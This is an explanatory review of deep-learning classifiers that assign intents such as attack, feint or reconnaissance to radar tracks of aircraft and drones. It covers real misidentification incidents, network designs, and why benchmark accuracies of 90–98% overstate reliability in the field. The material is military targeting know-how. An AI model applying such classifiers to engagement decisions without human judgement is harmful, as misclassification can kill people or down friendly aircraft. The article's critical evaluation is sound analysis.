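# How reliable are deep-learning intent classifiers for aircraft and drones outside their training data?

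## What does it mean to recognise the intent of an aircraft or drone?

Intent recognition means using an observed aircraft or drone's motion and other sensor data to assign it one purpose from a list, such as attack, reconnaissance, delivery or transit. Each purpose is called an intent class. People still make most of these judgements in air defence and around airports, prisons and power stations, but in recent years researchers have trained deep neural networks to make them. A deep neural network is a layered mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example flights. Such a network is useful only if it also correctly labels flights unlike those examples, which is much harder to establish than accuracy on familiar flights.

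Mistaking a threat for a harmless object, or the reverse, can do serious harm. On 28 January 2024, a radar at Tower 22, a small US Army outpost in Jordan, picked up an unknown object approaching from the south while the watch crew was following a friendly drone in to land. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered the base to take cover. About four minutes later, an attack drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people (Stars and Stripes, 2025, reporting on the Army's investigation). Crew members told investigators they had noticed only two objects, which they took for birds or something too far away to matter.

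The opposite error, a false alarm, occurred near Fort Hancock, Texas, in February 2026. US forces used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The agency had not told the Pentagon about the flight, CBS News reported in *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The mistake led to the loss of one government drone and the closure of some airspace, but a false alarm against an aircraft with people aboard would be far worse. Earlier that month, border officers had fired a laser at a suspected cartel drone that now appears to have been a party balloon, an official told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), and the authorities briefly shut the airspace over El Paso.

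Each of these mistakes involved more than intent. At Tower 22 the crew had not established that the object was a drone, and at Fort Hancock the missing fact was who owned the drone. Software that inferred intent from motion might even have made the Fort Hancock case worse, since a border agency's drone on patrol presumably flies much like a hostile one on reconnaissance.

### Where intent sits in the chain

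Official descriptions of counter-drone work often have no separate step for intent. A briefing from HDIAC (2022), a US defence information centre, lists four steps: detect, locate and track, classify and identify, mitigate. Analysts at RUSI (2024), a British defence think tank, put classification, discrimination and cueing between detection and engagement. Researchers who work on intent add it after identification. *Estimation of drone intention using trajectory frequency* (Yun, Anderson and Fioranelli, 2023) lists four tasks in order: detection and tracking; identification; behaviour analysis and intention estimation; and the decision. According to the paper, typical systems fully automate the first task but still need people for the rest.

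For a drone, the chain begins with detection, which establishes that a radar echo is an object and not noise. Tracking joins successive echoes into a track, the time series of positions and velocities that a sensor estimates for one object. Identification establishes what the object is (a bird, a quadcopter, a light aircraft) and sometimes whose it is. Intent recognition estimates what it is there to do. Threat ranking then determines which of several objects to deal with first. The last step is the response, which can range from a phone call to firing a missile.

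Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *A Framework and Method for Intention Recognition to Counter Drones*, simulated the later steps for an electricity substation. Their network first picks out drones with ordinary work to do nearby. The method leaves these out of the threat ranking, including any that the network has misclassified. It ranks the others by a threat score, which is the unweighted average of three numbers. The first is higher the closer the drone is projected to come to the substation, the second is higher the sooner it will reach that closest point, and the third is higher the lower it flies.

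Errors in the early steps also carry over into later ones. *An Intent Modeling and Inference Framework* (Kaza, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) assumes that detection and tracking have already succeeded. An accuracy figure obtained on that assumption does not account for birds, balloons or undetected objects.

Recognising intent is a separate step because a drone's hardware alone does not determine the threat it poses. Analysts at MITRE (2019), a US research organisation, ranked the operator's intentions as the most important factor in the threat from a small drone, and noted that the vast majority of flights are lawful. Camera footage of explosives under the fuselage is better evidence of purpose than any flight path, but flight paths are more practical to collect. Yun and colleagues point out that such cameras have a narrow field of view and can follow only a few drones at once, whereas a radar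 can track many in all weathers.

### Purpose, destination and objective

Researchers use the word "intent" for at least three different things, and a classifier that does well on one may not do well on another.

Its *purpose* might be to film the match or to drop a grenade. Yun and colleagues use the word in this sense and call it the highest level of intention, because it gives the reason for the behaviour. Classifiers that output "attack" or "delivery" are meant to identify purpose.

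Its *destination* is the stadium, whatever it means to do there. *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023) defines intent as the destination or next waypoint, and its method estimates this while tracking the drone. The test data included real radar measurements of a drone surveying an area near the port of Antwerp, with the drone's own GPS log as a reference. A predicted destination is easy to check because the drone either arrives or does not, but it gives a guard less information because it leaves out what the drone will do there. Yun and colleagues object to an earlier method of this kind because it covers only a drone's tendency to enter or stay in some part of the airspace.

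The *objective* is whatever the drone's controller, human or software, is trying to optimise from moment to moment, for instance staying close to a planned line without wasting energy. Kaza and colleagues list a 2023 study by Perrusquía that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from a drone's states and control inputs, the mathematical function its controller seems to be optimising. Two drones can have the same objective but different purposes, for example if one carries a camera and the other a bomb.

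Kaza and colleagues try to link purpose to motion with a formal definition. For a given environment and a guarded zone within it, an intent consists of a random sequence of critical waypoints r₁, r₂, … and a motion process Φ, which takes the drone's state at one time step to its state at the next, s(k+1) = Φ(s(k)). For each waypoint rₙ, there must be a time step at which the drone comes within a small distance ε of it with probability above 1 − δ, where δ is also small. Surveillance could then be, for example, a slow pass through three regions along the fence, and a direct attack a path that ends inside it. This makes intent computable, but it defines a purpose by the routes somebody expects it to produce. Kaza and colleagues note that planners who agree on a word may attach different motion patterns to it, and that surveillance of a stadium looks different from surveillance of an office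 building.

### Lists for war and lists for work

Military lists of intents consist of moves in a fight. A typical air-defence list contains attack, feint (a mock attack to draw the defenders' attention), penetration (slipping through the defences), surveillance, reconnaissance, jamming and retreat. Civil lists consist mostly of jobs and a few crimes. Drones near a prison may be smuggling, and drones near a runway may be obstructing aircraft by accident, so Yun and colleagues argue for a separate list for each kind of guarded site. The simulated benchmark *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a shared data set for comparing methods, uses military-sounding classes for a drone near a monitored building, which puts it somewhere between the two traditions.

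| Setting | Intent classes |
|---|---|
| Military air defence, typical list | attack, feint, penetration, surveillance, reconnaissance, jamming, retreat |
| Monitored building (Chen and colleagues) | transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike, escape |
| Guarded site (Yun and colleagues) | image acquisition, smuggling, kamikaze attack |
| Fenced-off zone (Kaza and colleagues) | direct attack or payload drop, surveillance, criminal-harmful, harmless |
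| Substation (Wang and colleagues) | spraying, orbit flight, power-line inspection, free flight |
| Drone traffic (Perrusquía, 2024, as listed by Kaza and colleagues) | mapping, point-to-point flight, package delivery, perimeter flight |

The intents on these lists don't match from one paper to another. Wang and colleagues label a drone circling a wind turbine as "orbit flight", an inspection job they treat as non-offensive, while Chen and colleagues treat orbiting as a sign of reconnaissance. The two systems can therefore disagree about whether the same flight is a concern, even when both are working as designed. Wang and colleagues also have no attack class, so attackers fall into "free flight" with hobbyists and anyone else whose route fits none of the three jobs.

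Some intent classes differ more in what the operator plans than in how the aircraft moves. A feint works only while it looks like an attack, and a probe, in AeroIntent, is an approach that tests a boundary without committing to impact. Early in the flight, the track may contain nothing that would let even the best classifier distinguish either one from a real attack.

### Nobody observes an intent

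A radar measures an object's position and speed, but its purpose is known only to the operator or recorded in a mission file that the defender can't see. To train a classifier, somebody has to decide what each example flight was for. In AeroIntent, the label is the objective of the computer program that generated the flight. Yun and colleagues reasoned from the mission that an attacker would fly fast to hit harder and survive the defences, while a smuggler would fly low and slow to protect the goods. These assumptions are sensible, but a network trained on such flights learns how the researchers expect attackers to fly, and real attackers may fly differently.

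### The vocabulary of scores

A *feature* is any quantity that a classifier takes as input or computes from the track. The features Chen and colleagues use include radial velocity and path efficiency. Radial velocity is the speed at which the drone moves towards or away from a reference point. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance between the start and end of the track divided by the length of the path flown, so it is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for a full circle.

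The *training set* is the collection of labelled flights used to tune the network, and the *test set* is a separate collection used to score it. AeroIntent has 990 simulated sequences. For each experiment, Chen and colleagues use 576 for training, 189 to decide when to stop training, and 225 (45 per class) for the test. The sequences come from only 22 trajectory-generating programs, each run in three landscapes with 15 combinations of airframe and payload, so a random split would put near-copies of the training flights into the test set. Chen and colleagues therefore hold out whole programs. A *program-disjoint test* is one in which every flight comes from a program not used in training.

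*Accuracy* is the share of all test flights that the classifier labels correctly. *Recall* is the share of true members of one class that it labels correctly, so recall on attacks is the share of actual attacks it catches. *Precision* on attacks is the share of the flights it labels as attacks that really are attacks.

Accuracy and recall can differ greatly when one class is rare. Suppose that 1,010 drones pass a site in a year and ten are hostile. A classifier that labels every drone harmless has an accuracy of 99 per cent and a recall of zero on hostile drones. A second classifier detects nine of the ten but also raises an alarm on 50 harmless drones. Its accuracy is lower, at 95 per cent, and only nine of its 59 alarms are real. It is still the only useful one for a guard, because the first never raises an alarm.

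*Macro-F1* makes this visible. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a class of ten hostile drones counts as much as a class of a thousand harmless ones. The do-nothing classifier scores about 0.50 and the other about 0.62, which ranks them correctly. Macro-F1 does not account for the fact that a missed attack may do more harm than a false alarm, so someone has to weigh that separately.

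On a balanced test, accuracy and macro-F1 are close. Chen and colleagues' best system averaged 71.56 per cent accuracy and 69.84 per cent macro-F1 on program-disjoint tests. Even specialists can easily confuse the two measures. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, an audit of the benchmark, Su and Zhang (2026) quote the accuracy figure of 71.56 as macro-F1.

The *training distribution* is the population of flights, sensors and conditions from which the training examples come. *Distribution shift* is any difference between that population and the conditions in which people use the classifier. Wind, a different make of radar, a new type of drone or an enemy who changes tactics can cause it. A program-disjoint test introduces one controlled kind of shift, new flight patterns, while the simulator and its sensors stay the same.

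### Who builds these systems, and who uses them

The published work comes largely from universities, often with defence or policing in mind. The US Office of Naval Research Global funded Yun and colleagues, who worked at Cranfield, Glasgow and Delft. Kaza and colleagues are at the University of Ottawa and Canada's National Research Council. Much of the recent work comes from China. Wang and colleagues are at Fudan University and the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology, and the AeroIntent team is mainly at Tongji University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus.

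These classifiers are research prototypes, and most have been tested only on simulated flights. In *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2025) review the field and propose a language model for the task. They criticise classifiers trained on limited data with fixed labels for coping poorly with unstructured or adversarial situations. Two of the studies they review use the target's pitch and roll angles as input, which are directly available in a simulator but not ordinarily measured by ground radar.

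Little public information is available about deployed products. In 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, chose Lattice, a command-and-control program from the US company Anduril, under an $87 million order. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, lists its functions as detection, tracking, classification and engagement of drone threats. Janes, the defence publisher, adds sensor fusion and automated fire control, citing the company. Neither description mentions inferring a drone's purpose. Lattice may still do so, since companies seldom publish the internals of military software, but no public test results show how well.

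American policy leaves the judgement of intent to people. Under guidance summarised in the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, commanders at US bases may, since December 2025, treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat in itself and decide based on the "totality of circumstances". According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, a handbook that JIATF 401 published in July 2026 assigns AI to sort sensor data and flag anomalies, but leaves decisions about what to engage to humans. The handbook also warns against assessing a threat from the aircraft alone. It says a defender needs to consider who is likely to be flying in the area, how they control the drone and what they want, almost none of which is available to a classifier that receives only a track.

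## How does a neural network turn a radar track into an intent label?

In many published intent classifiers, the network receives a table of flight data, with one row per moment and one column per feature, and returns a probability for each intent class. The most probable class becomes the label. Teng, Song and colleagues built a typical early version at China's Air Force Engineering University, described in *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (2021). Most later designs replace some of its parts or add new ones.

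### Twelve frames of sixteen numbers

Teng and colleagues took their data from a simulator of close-range combat between drones. Each sample consists of 12 consecutive frames, half a second apart, spanning 5.5 seconds. They chose a sequence because an opponent can easily mislead a method that classifies intent from a single moment. A fighter at the speeds they quote (735 to 1,470 km/h) covers roughly one to two kilometres in 5.5 seconds, but a quadcopter flying at 15 metres per second covers only about 80 metres, which may be too little to distinguish a patrol circuit from a straight approach.

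Each frame has 16 features, and only six come fairly directly from a radar track: the target's altitude, speed, acceleration, heading angle, azimuth and distance. A seventh, manoeuvre type, sorts the motion into one of 11 kinds, such as a dive or a left climb. Four on/off values cover radar emissions and jamming. Three more give the altitude, speed and acceleration of the defender's own aircraft. The last two are an "air combat capability factor" for each side, which combines seven ratings, such as manoeuvrability and weapon performance. The defender looks this factor up in a database, so it has to identify the type of aircraft before the network can estimate its intent. A home-built drone would probably not be in the database.

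These features have very different units, and altitude in metres would swamp an on/off value. Teng and colleagues therefore rescale each feature to the range 0 to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the raw value, and min and max are the smallest and largest values of that feature in the data. If the altitudes run from 100 to 11,000 metres, an aircraft at 600 metres gets 500/10,900, or about 0.05. An aircraft at 12,100 metres would get 1.10, which is outside the range the network trained on, but nothing in the design flags it as unusual.

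The samples come from a sliding window. Frames 1 to 12 make one sample and frames 2 to 13 make the next, so neighbouring samples share 11 frames.

### The recurrent layer

The 12 scaled frames now enter a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It processes them in order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers known as the hidden state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced this unit for translating between English and French. At each frame t, the version in Teng and colleagues' network performs four calculations:

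rₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁)

zₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁))

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

In these formulas, xₜ is the list of 16 scaled features and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous frame. The W's and U's are matrices of weights, which training adjusts. σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gate rₜ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate state h̃ₜ. The update gate zₜ sets how far the new state hₜ moves from the old state towards the candidate.

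Take one entry of the hidden state, with an old value of 0.8 and a candidate value of −0.2. If the update gate is 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.70, so the unit keeps most of what it had. If the gate is 0.9, the new value is −0.10, and the latest frame has almost entirely replaced the past. Every entry has its own gates, so some can track quick changes like a sudden dive while others hold on to a slow trend, such as shrinking distance. Cho and colleagues could not get meaningful results from a plain tanh unit without gates. (Their formula attaches zₜ to the old state and 1 − zₜ to the candidate, the reverse of the version above. The two are equivalent once the weights have adjusted.)

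Teng and colleagues run two GRUs over the same window, one from frame 1 to frame 12 and the other from frame 12 back to frame 1. The output for each frame depends on both hidden states, which is why the network is called a bidirectional GRU, or BiGRU. They used an automated search to look for the network sizes and training settings with the lowest error rate. The result was three hidden layers with 334, 10 and 338 units, where 10 was the smallest size the search allowed. These sizes have no tactical meaning, and a different set of simulated flights might well have led to others.

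### Attention

The BiGRU produces one list of numbers for each frame, and the network has to combine the 12 lists into one. It does so with an attention layer, which computes a weighted average:

eₜ = tanh(W₄sₜ + b₄)

αₜ = exp(eₜ · u) / Σᵢ exp(eᵢ · u)

Y = Σₜ αₜsₜ

Here sₜ is the BiGRU's output for frame t, and W₄, b₄ and u are learned in training. The product eₜ · u is a single number, the relevance score of frame t. The middle formula turns the 12 scores into 12 positive weights αₜ that add to 1, and Y is the resulting weighted average. If every frame had the same score, each would get a weight of 1/12. A frame in which the target turns sharply towards the defender might get a much larger weight.

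Teng and colleagues' formula for this layer gives one weight to each frame, after the recurrent layer has already mixed the features together. The layer therefore cannot weight individual features, although they say it makes altitude and heading count for more when an aircraft is trying to penetrate the defences. At best, an operator can use the weights to see roughly which half-second mattered most, because the bidirectional output for any one frame also contains information from the other 11.

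### From scores to a label

A final layer multiplies Y by another matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives seven scores, a₁ to a₇. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The numerator is the exponential of the score for class k, and the denominator is the sum of the exponentials of all seven class scores. The scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

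| Intent class | Score a | exp(a) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3.0 | 20.09 | 53.6% |
| Feint | 2.5 | 12.18 | 32.5% |
| Penetration | 1.0 | 2.72 | 7.3% |
| Surveillance | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2.7% |
| Reconnaissance | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2.7% |
| Electronic jamming | −1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0% |
| Retreat | −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.4% |

The exponentials add up to 37.49, so attack gets 20.09/37.49, or 53.6 per cent, and the system outputs "attack". If it shows only the label, the operator can't see that feint got 32.5 per cent.

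Training compares these probabilities with the correct label. The penalty for one sample, called the cross-entropy loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. For the sample in the table, it is 0.62 if the flight was an attack and 1.12 if it was a feint. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Teng and colleagues went through the training set 200 times. A rule-based program assigned most of their labels, and experts corrected the ambiguous ones.

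### Convolution and attention to features

The same research group published a second design that year in *Attention-TCN-BiGRU* (Teng, Song and Guo, 2021) to fix two weaknesses of earlier recurrent networks. Those networks gave every feature the same importance, even when features pointed to different intents, and were less good at picking out short local patterns.

For the first problem, they put an attention layer at the front of the network, before any other layer mixes the features. A softmax at each frame gives every feature a weight. The layer averages each feature's weights over the window and multiplies the feature by that average. The other paper describes such weighting only in its text. On their data, distance, altitude, speed and heading angle received the largest weights.

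For short patterns they added a temporal convolutional network, or TCN. A convolution slides a small set of weights, the filter, along the sequence and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same filter can respond to a dive early or late in the window. Theirs is causal, which means that it uses only the current frame and earlier ones, and dilated, which means that it can skip frames:

F(s) = f(0)x(s) + f(1)x(s − d) + … + f(k − 1)x(s − (k − 1)d)

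In this formula, s is the current frame, f is the filter, k is its length and d is the spacing between the frames it uses. One layer spans (k − 1)d + 1 frames, so with k = 4 it spans four frames when d = 1 and seven when d = 2. The network stacks two layers of each kind, which together span 19 frames, more than the whole window. Two BiGRU layers then process the result, and a softmax over the same seven intents gives the label.

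The inputs in *Attention-TCN-BiGRU* are more questionable than the architecture. The model uses radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar, as a proxy for aircraft type, which is sensible because a defender can measure it. But another of the 12 features is public opinion, which the researchers grade on a five-level scale using sources such as governments and the media. This may help in a simulation, but public opinion would be hard to measure consistently in a real conflict.

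### Missing data and similar classes

Radars lose targets behind buildings and in clutter, and an opponent may jam them. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty*, object that earlier methods assume complete information. Their network, BLAC, fills gaps in the track before classifying it. For numerical features such as speed, it fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the known points. For on/off features, it copies a nearby value. This works well when the aircraft flew smoothly during the gap, but if it made a sharp turn and came back, the spline replaces the manoeuvre with a gentle path.

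BLAC uses nine features over 12 frames and has six intent classes. Its attention applies one set of weights to time steps and another to features. The recurrent layer is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design than the GRU, with a separate memory cell and more gates. The network has only about 39,000 adjustable parameters.

Niu and colleagues also add contrastive learning to help separate classes that look alike. During training, an extra penalty pulls the internal representations of flights with the same label closer together and pushes those with different labels apart, so flights that the ordinary loss would leave near the boundary between two classes end up further from it. This can sharpen a difference between attack and feint only if the training data contains one.

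### Relations between features, and a second opinion

Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *KGTLIR*, argue that most networks model how features change over time but neglect how they relate to one another. High speed, for example, means something different at 100 metres than at 10,000. Their design runs four dilated causal convolutions with different spacings side by side, then passes the results to a graph attention network. This treats feature vectors as nodes in a graph and links those that are similar. For linked nodes i and j it computes a weight:

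αᵢⱼ = exp(LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])) / Σₖ exp(LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ ‖ Whₖ]))

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two nodes' vectors, W and a contain adjustable weights, and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and the sum runs over all of i's neighbours. The network computes each node's new vector by taking a weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed vectors Whⱼ and applying another nonlinear function. Cao and colleagues call this "spatial" information, though it describes relations between features, not positions in the sky.

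The researchers are also concerned about the consequences of confusing similar intents, so they multiply each class's part of the loss by a weight and update the weights after every training round using the network's accuracy, recall and F1. Because the weights depend on these scores, they do not reflect which mistakes would be worst in a war.

The most distinctive addition is a second model, a knowledge graph. It stores facts about the target's motion, attributes and sensors as linked entries, along with rules and relations that experts consider relevant. It also computes its own probability for each intent. Cao and colleagues combine the two models by multiplying their probabilities for each intent and rescaling the products to add up to 1.

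In one example, the deep network gives attack 35 per cent and another intent 65 per cent, while the knowledge graph gives them 48 and 13. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each intent gives 0.166 and 0.085, which rescale to 66 per cent for attack and 34 per cent for the other, so the label changes to attack. A third intent gets 35 per cent from the knowledge graph but only 0.01 per cent from the deep network, and its combined figure is 0.02 per cent. If the network wrongly gives an intent a probability near zero, the combined figure can therefore stay near zero even when the knowledge graph gives that intent a much higher probability. Multiplying also treats the models as independent evidence, although both start from the same data about the target.

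### Turning behaviour into words

Some intents are much rarer than others, and a network trained on few examples of an intent tends to miss it. In *From Behavior to Natural Language* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues address this by having the network describe the intent in words. A compression module shortens the long behaviour record. A Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then encodes the shortened record and generates a description word by word. As Lei and colleagues explain in their review, the last step compares the description with a library of labels and picks the one that matches.

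Rare and common intents can share words, so the network can apply some of what it learns from one to the other. Li and colleagues also pretrain the network on three tasks before it learns to name intents, including one that matches behaviour records to text. They report about 79 per cent accuracy on unevenly distributed data. According to Lei and colleagues, users can extend the label library without retraining the network. But a new label helps only if the network generates words close to it, and it may not do so for behaviour it has never encountered.

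*JTD-UAV* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. The system tracks a drone in thermal video and answers questions about what it is doing. The researchers built it because, they argue, anti-drone systems follow a drone's position without describing its behaviour or intent. Their data set has 1,328 video sequences and about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs.

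Lei and colleagues want to avoid both fixed label lists and the need for complete input in a fixed format. In their simulated demonstration, friendly drones send a cloud-based model each enemy drone's position, velocity and apparent payload, with a confidence score for the payload. To save bandwidth, they send the image only when that confidence is low. The prompt can include the scene, the rules of engagement and the defender's priorities, because the same manoeuvre may mean different things in different places. The model outputs a likely intent for each enemy drone and suggested responses.

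Lei and colleagues demonstrated this flexibility on a single scenario and did not measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues later tried a similar prompt on AeroIntent with a small two-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on the task. It got about 20 per cent right, which is no better than guessing among five equally common classes. A larger model might do better, so this result is stronger evidence against relying on the prompt alone than against language models in general.

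### Softmax has no "none of these"

A softmax produces probabilities that always add up to 1 across the listed classes. If Teng and colleagues' network had been given the El Paso balloon's track, it would have labeled the balloon with one of seven combat intents. A classifier that must choose one of its known classes, even for an object that belongs to none of them, is called a *closed-set classifier*.

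With seven classes, the highest probability can never be below one in seven, and it is often far above that, even for an object unlike anything in the training data. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 5 from every score in the table above lowers attack from 3.0 to −2.0 and retreat from −2.0 to −7.0, but the probabilities don't change, and attack still gets 53.6 per cent. If low scores for every class were a sign that the flight resembled nothing in the training data, the probabilities would not show it.

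Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, studied this problem in image recognition. Rejecting any image whose top probability fell below a threshold helped somewhat, but only a small fraction of unknown images had low probabilities for every class. Even unrecognizable artificial images could be assigned to a class with high confidence. One reason is that a class's probability rises when the other classes' scores fall, even if its own score stays the same.

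Adding an "other" class is a partial remedy, and Wang and colleagues' "free flight" class for the substation works somewhat like one. Bendale and Boult accept that such a class can cover unwanted objects the designers already have in mind, but point out that nobody can collect examples of every unknown object. The later designs mostly still restrict the output to a fixed set of intents. KGTLIR's combined probabilities add up to 1 over the same seven intents, and Chen and colleagues' language model applies a softmax to five candidate answers. A model that generates free text could in principle output "balloon", but a system that then matches the text to a fixed library may still convert it to a known intent.

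### "Bidirectional" does not mean predictive

Teng and colleagues write that a BiGRU uses information from "future moments", meaning later frames within the same window. When the network computes its output for frame 5, the backward GRU has already processed frames 12 down to 6. For frame 12, the most recent, the backward GRU has processed only that frame. In their main recognition experiment, all 12 frames had been observed before the network ran.

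Their system also has a forecasting module, in which a separate BiGRU extrapolates each feature from its previous eight values. The forecast replaces the twelfth frame, so the operator gets a label half a second sooner. Accuracy barely changed with one forecast frame but fell to about 70 per cent with two, because the forecasting errors accumulated. Such extrapolation continues the motion so far and cannot anticipate a decision the opposing pilot has not yet made.

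The label depends only on the 12 frames in the window, so a drone that circled a base ten minutes ago and is now flying straight gives the network the same input as one that has flown straight all along, if their features in those frames match.

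## What do reported accuracies of 90 to 98 per cent measure?

An accuracy of 90 or 98 per cent in a published paper measures how often the network's answers match the labels in the data set. It indicates how often the network would identify intent correctly in service only if the labels record what each pilot or operator meant to do and the test flights are as unfamiliar to the network as those it would classify in service. Few published tests meet both conditions.

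The table below compares the four systems already described with two others. *Hybrid Deep Neural Networks for Drone High Level Intent Classification* (Fraser, Perrusquía and colleagues, 2023) used real drone flights and simulated only the radar. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested a network against a far simpler method. For the preprint, the table uses a result that was measured on the finished code and added in the second version.

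| Work | Flights | Samples | Labels | Division | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, 2021 | combat simulator | 10,000 | rules; experts corrected ambiguous cases | 8,000 training, 2,000 test | 90.5% |
| Fraser and colleagues, 2023 | under 400 real flights, simulated radar | windows of 8 to 64 seconds | known task of each flight | training, validation and test sets | 97.8% |
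| Cao and colleagues, 2024 | air-combat simulator | 10,560 | intent set in the simulator; experts revised it | 8,448 training, 2,112 test | 98.48% |
| Niu and colleagues, 2025 | air-combat data | 16,000 | decision-makers' experience | 12,800 training, 3,200 test | 98.25% |
| Bayizere, 2026 | own simulator | 30-second windows | type of simulated flight | training and test data from one simulator | 94.9% |
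| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | simulator | 990 | objective of the generating program | 576 training, 189 validation, 225 test; whole programs held out | 71.56% |

The last column does not give a fair ranking of the systems, because each team tested its network on its own data. A BiGRU with attention scored 90.5 per cent on Teng and colleagues' data, and Niu and colleagues got 95.96 per cent when they trained a network of the same type on theirs. A plain LSTM scored 87.6 per cent on the first data set and 86.31 per cent on the second. The BiGRU's lead over the LSTM is therefore about three points on the first and nearly ten on the second. The two data sets have different features and different lists of intents, and nobody knows which is closer to real combat.

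### Why the flights are simulated

Researchers simulate flights because they have almost no labelled data from hostile ones. In *IH-TCGAN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that data are scarce because armed forces keep them secret and because battlefields are too complex and adversarial for easy collection. Cao and colleagues also list the scarcity of combat data among the field's open problems, and Bayizere found no public data set of real hostile swarms. Civil data are scarce too. Fraser and colleagues settled for four intent classes because so few open data sets of drone missions exist.

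Data described as "real" in this literature may be simulated. *IH-TCGAN* describes a network that generates extra training samples by imitating "real" ones, which came from a simulation system. A classifier trained only on the imitations scored 72.6 per cent on the simulator's samples, compared with more than 92 per cent when imitations made up less than half of the training set. Generated data can therefore closely resemble the data it imitates and still produce a considerably less accurate classifier, even when both are computer-generated.

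A simulator also lets researchers choose how common each intent is, which affects precision, the share of attack labels that are correct. In Teng and colleagues' data, 18 per cent of samples are attacks, another 18 per cent are feints, and none are harmless. The version of their system that forecasts the last frame had 90.6 per cent recall and 82.3 per cent precision on attacks. Given the share of attacks, those figures imply that it labelled about 4.3 per cent of all other samples as attacks. If it kept the same recall and false-alarm rate at a site where only 1 per cent of flights were attacks, only about 18 per cent of its attack labels would be correct. That figure could be higher, since feints cause many of the false alarms and would also be rare, or lower if the site had many hobby drones, for which the network has no class.

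### An answer key made by rule

Teng and colleagues do not publish the rules that produced most of their labels or say how many labels the experts corrected. They do describe the kind of knowledge such rules might contain, for example that an aircraft penetrating the defences flies at either 100 to 1,000 metres or 10 to 11 kilometres, and that one on reconnaissance usually has both its air-to-air and marine radars switched on.

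Suppose one rule labels a sample "penetration" if the aircraft is below 1,000 metres, is closing on the defender and has its radars off. Altitude, distance and radar status are among the network's 16 input features. Training adjusts the network to match the labels, which it can do most reliably by learning the rule's thresholds. The same rule also labels the test samples, so a network that has learned it will score close to 100 per cent, whether or not any real pilot behaves that way.

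Two networks that both score 90.5 per cent for agreement with the rules can differ widely in how often they identify the pilot's actual purpose. Suppose the rules identify it in 80 per cent of flights. If a network's disagreements all fall on flights that the rules had right, it identifies the purpose in only 80 − 9.5 = 70.5 per cent. If they all fall on flights that the rules had wrong, and the network is right each time, it identifies the purpose in 80 + 9.5 = 89.5 per cent.

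The rules may still be useful, since experienced air-defence officers presumably use similar ones, and a network that applied them quickly and consistently could help. But a program containing the original rules would apply them perfectly, so the network is worth having mainly where it can do what the rules cannot, such as cope with noisy or missing inputs. Accuracy on clean simulator samples doesn't measure that ability.

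Cao and colleagues started with labels closer to each aircraft's true purpose. Their simulator, the Air Combat Maneuvering Generator, recorded the intent that the researchers had set for each target, and air-combat experts then revised these labels. The revision could correct the label of a simulated aircraft that flew its mission badly, but it could also remove the cases that matter, in which deception succeeds. If the simulator told an aircraft to feint and an expert relabelled the feint as an attack because it looked like one, a classifier that was also deceived would be marked correct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that experts label these data from experience and that similar intents are hard to separate strictly in real combat.

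The type of labelling error matters as well as the number. *Aerial Target Intention Recognition Method Integrating Information Classification Processing* reports experiments with deliberately mislabelled training data. With ordinary training, accuracy was 68 per cent when half the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the other classes. It was only 50 per cent when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong but some classes tended to be mislabelled as particular others. Random errors partly cancel out over many samples, but the network learns consistent errors as if they were real patterns. The paper's own training method, designed to find and correct bad labels, reached 84 per cent in both cases, against 96 per cent with clean labels.

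Those drops were visible because the test labels had stayed correct. If a rule consistently labelled feints as attacks, the same error would be in both the training and the test labels, and the network would learn it without any drop in its score.

### The best of 200 scores

Teng and colleagues trained their classifier for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They measured its accuracy on the test set throughout and reported the highest value, 90.5 per cent. Nobody could choose the best epoch this way in service, because that requires knowing the true intents of the flights being classified.

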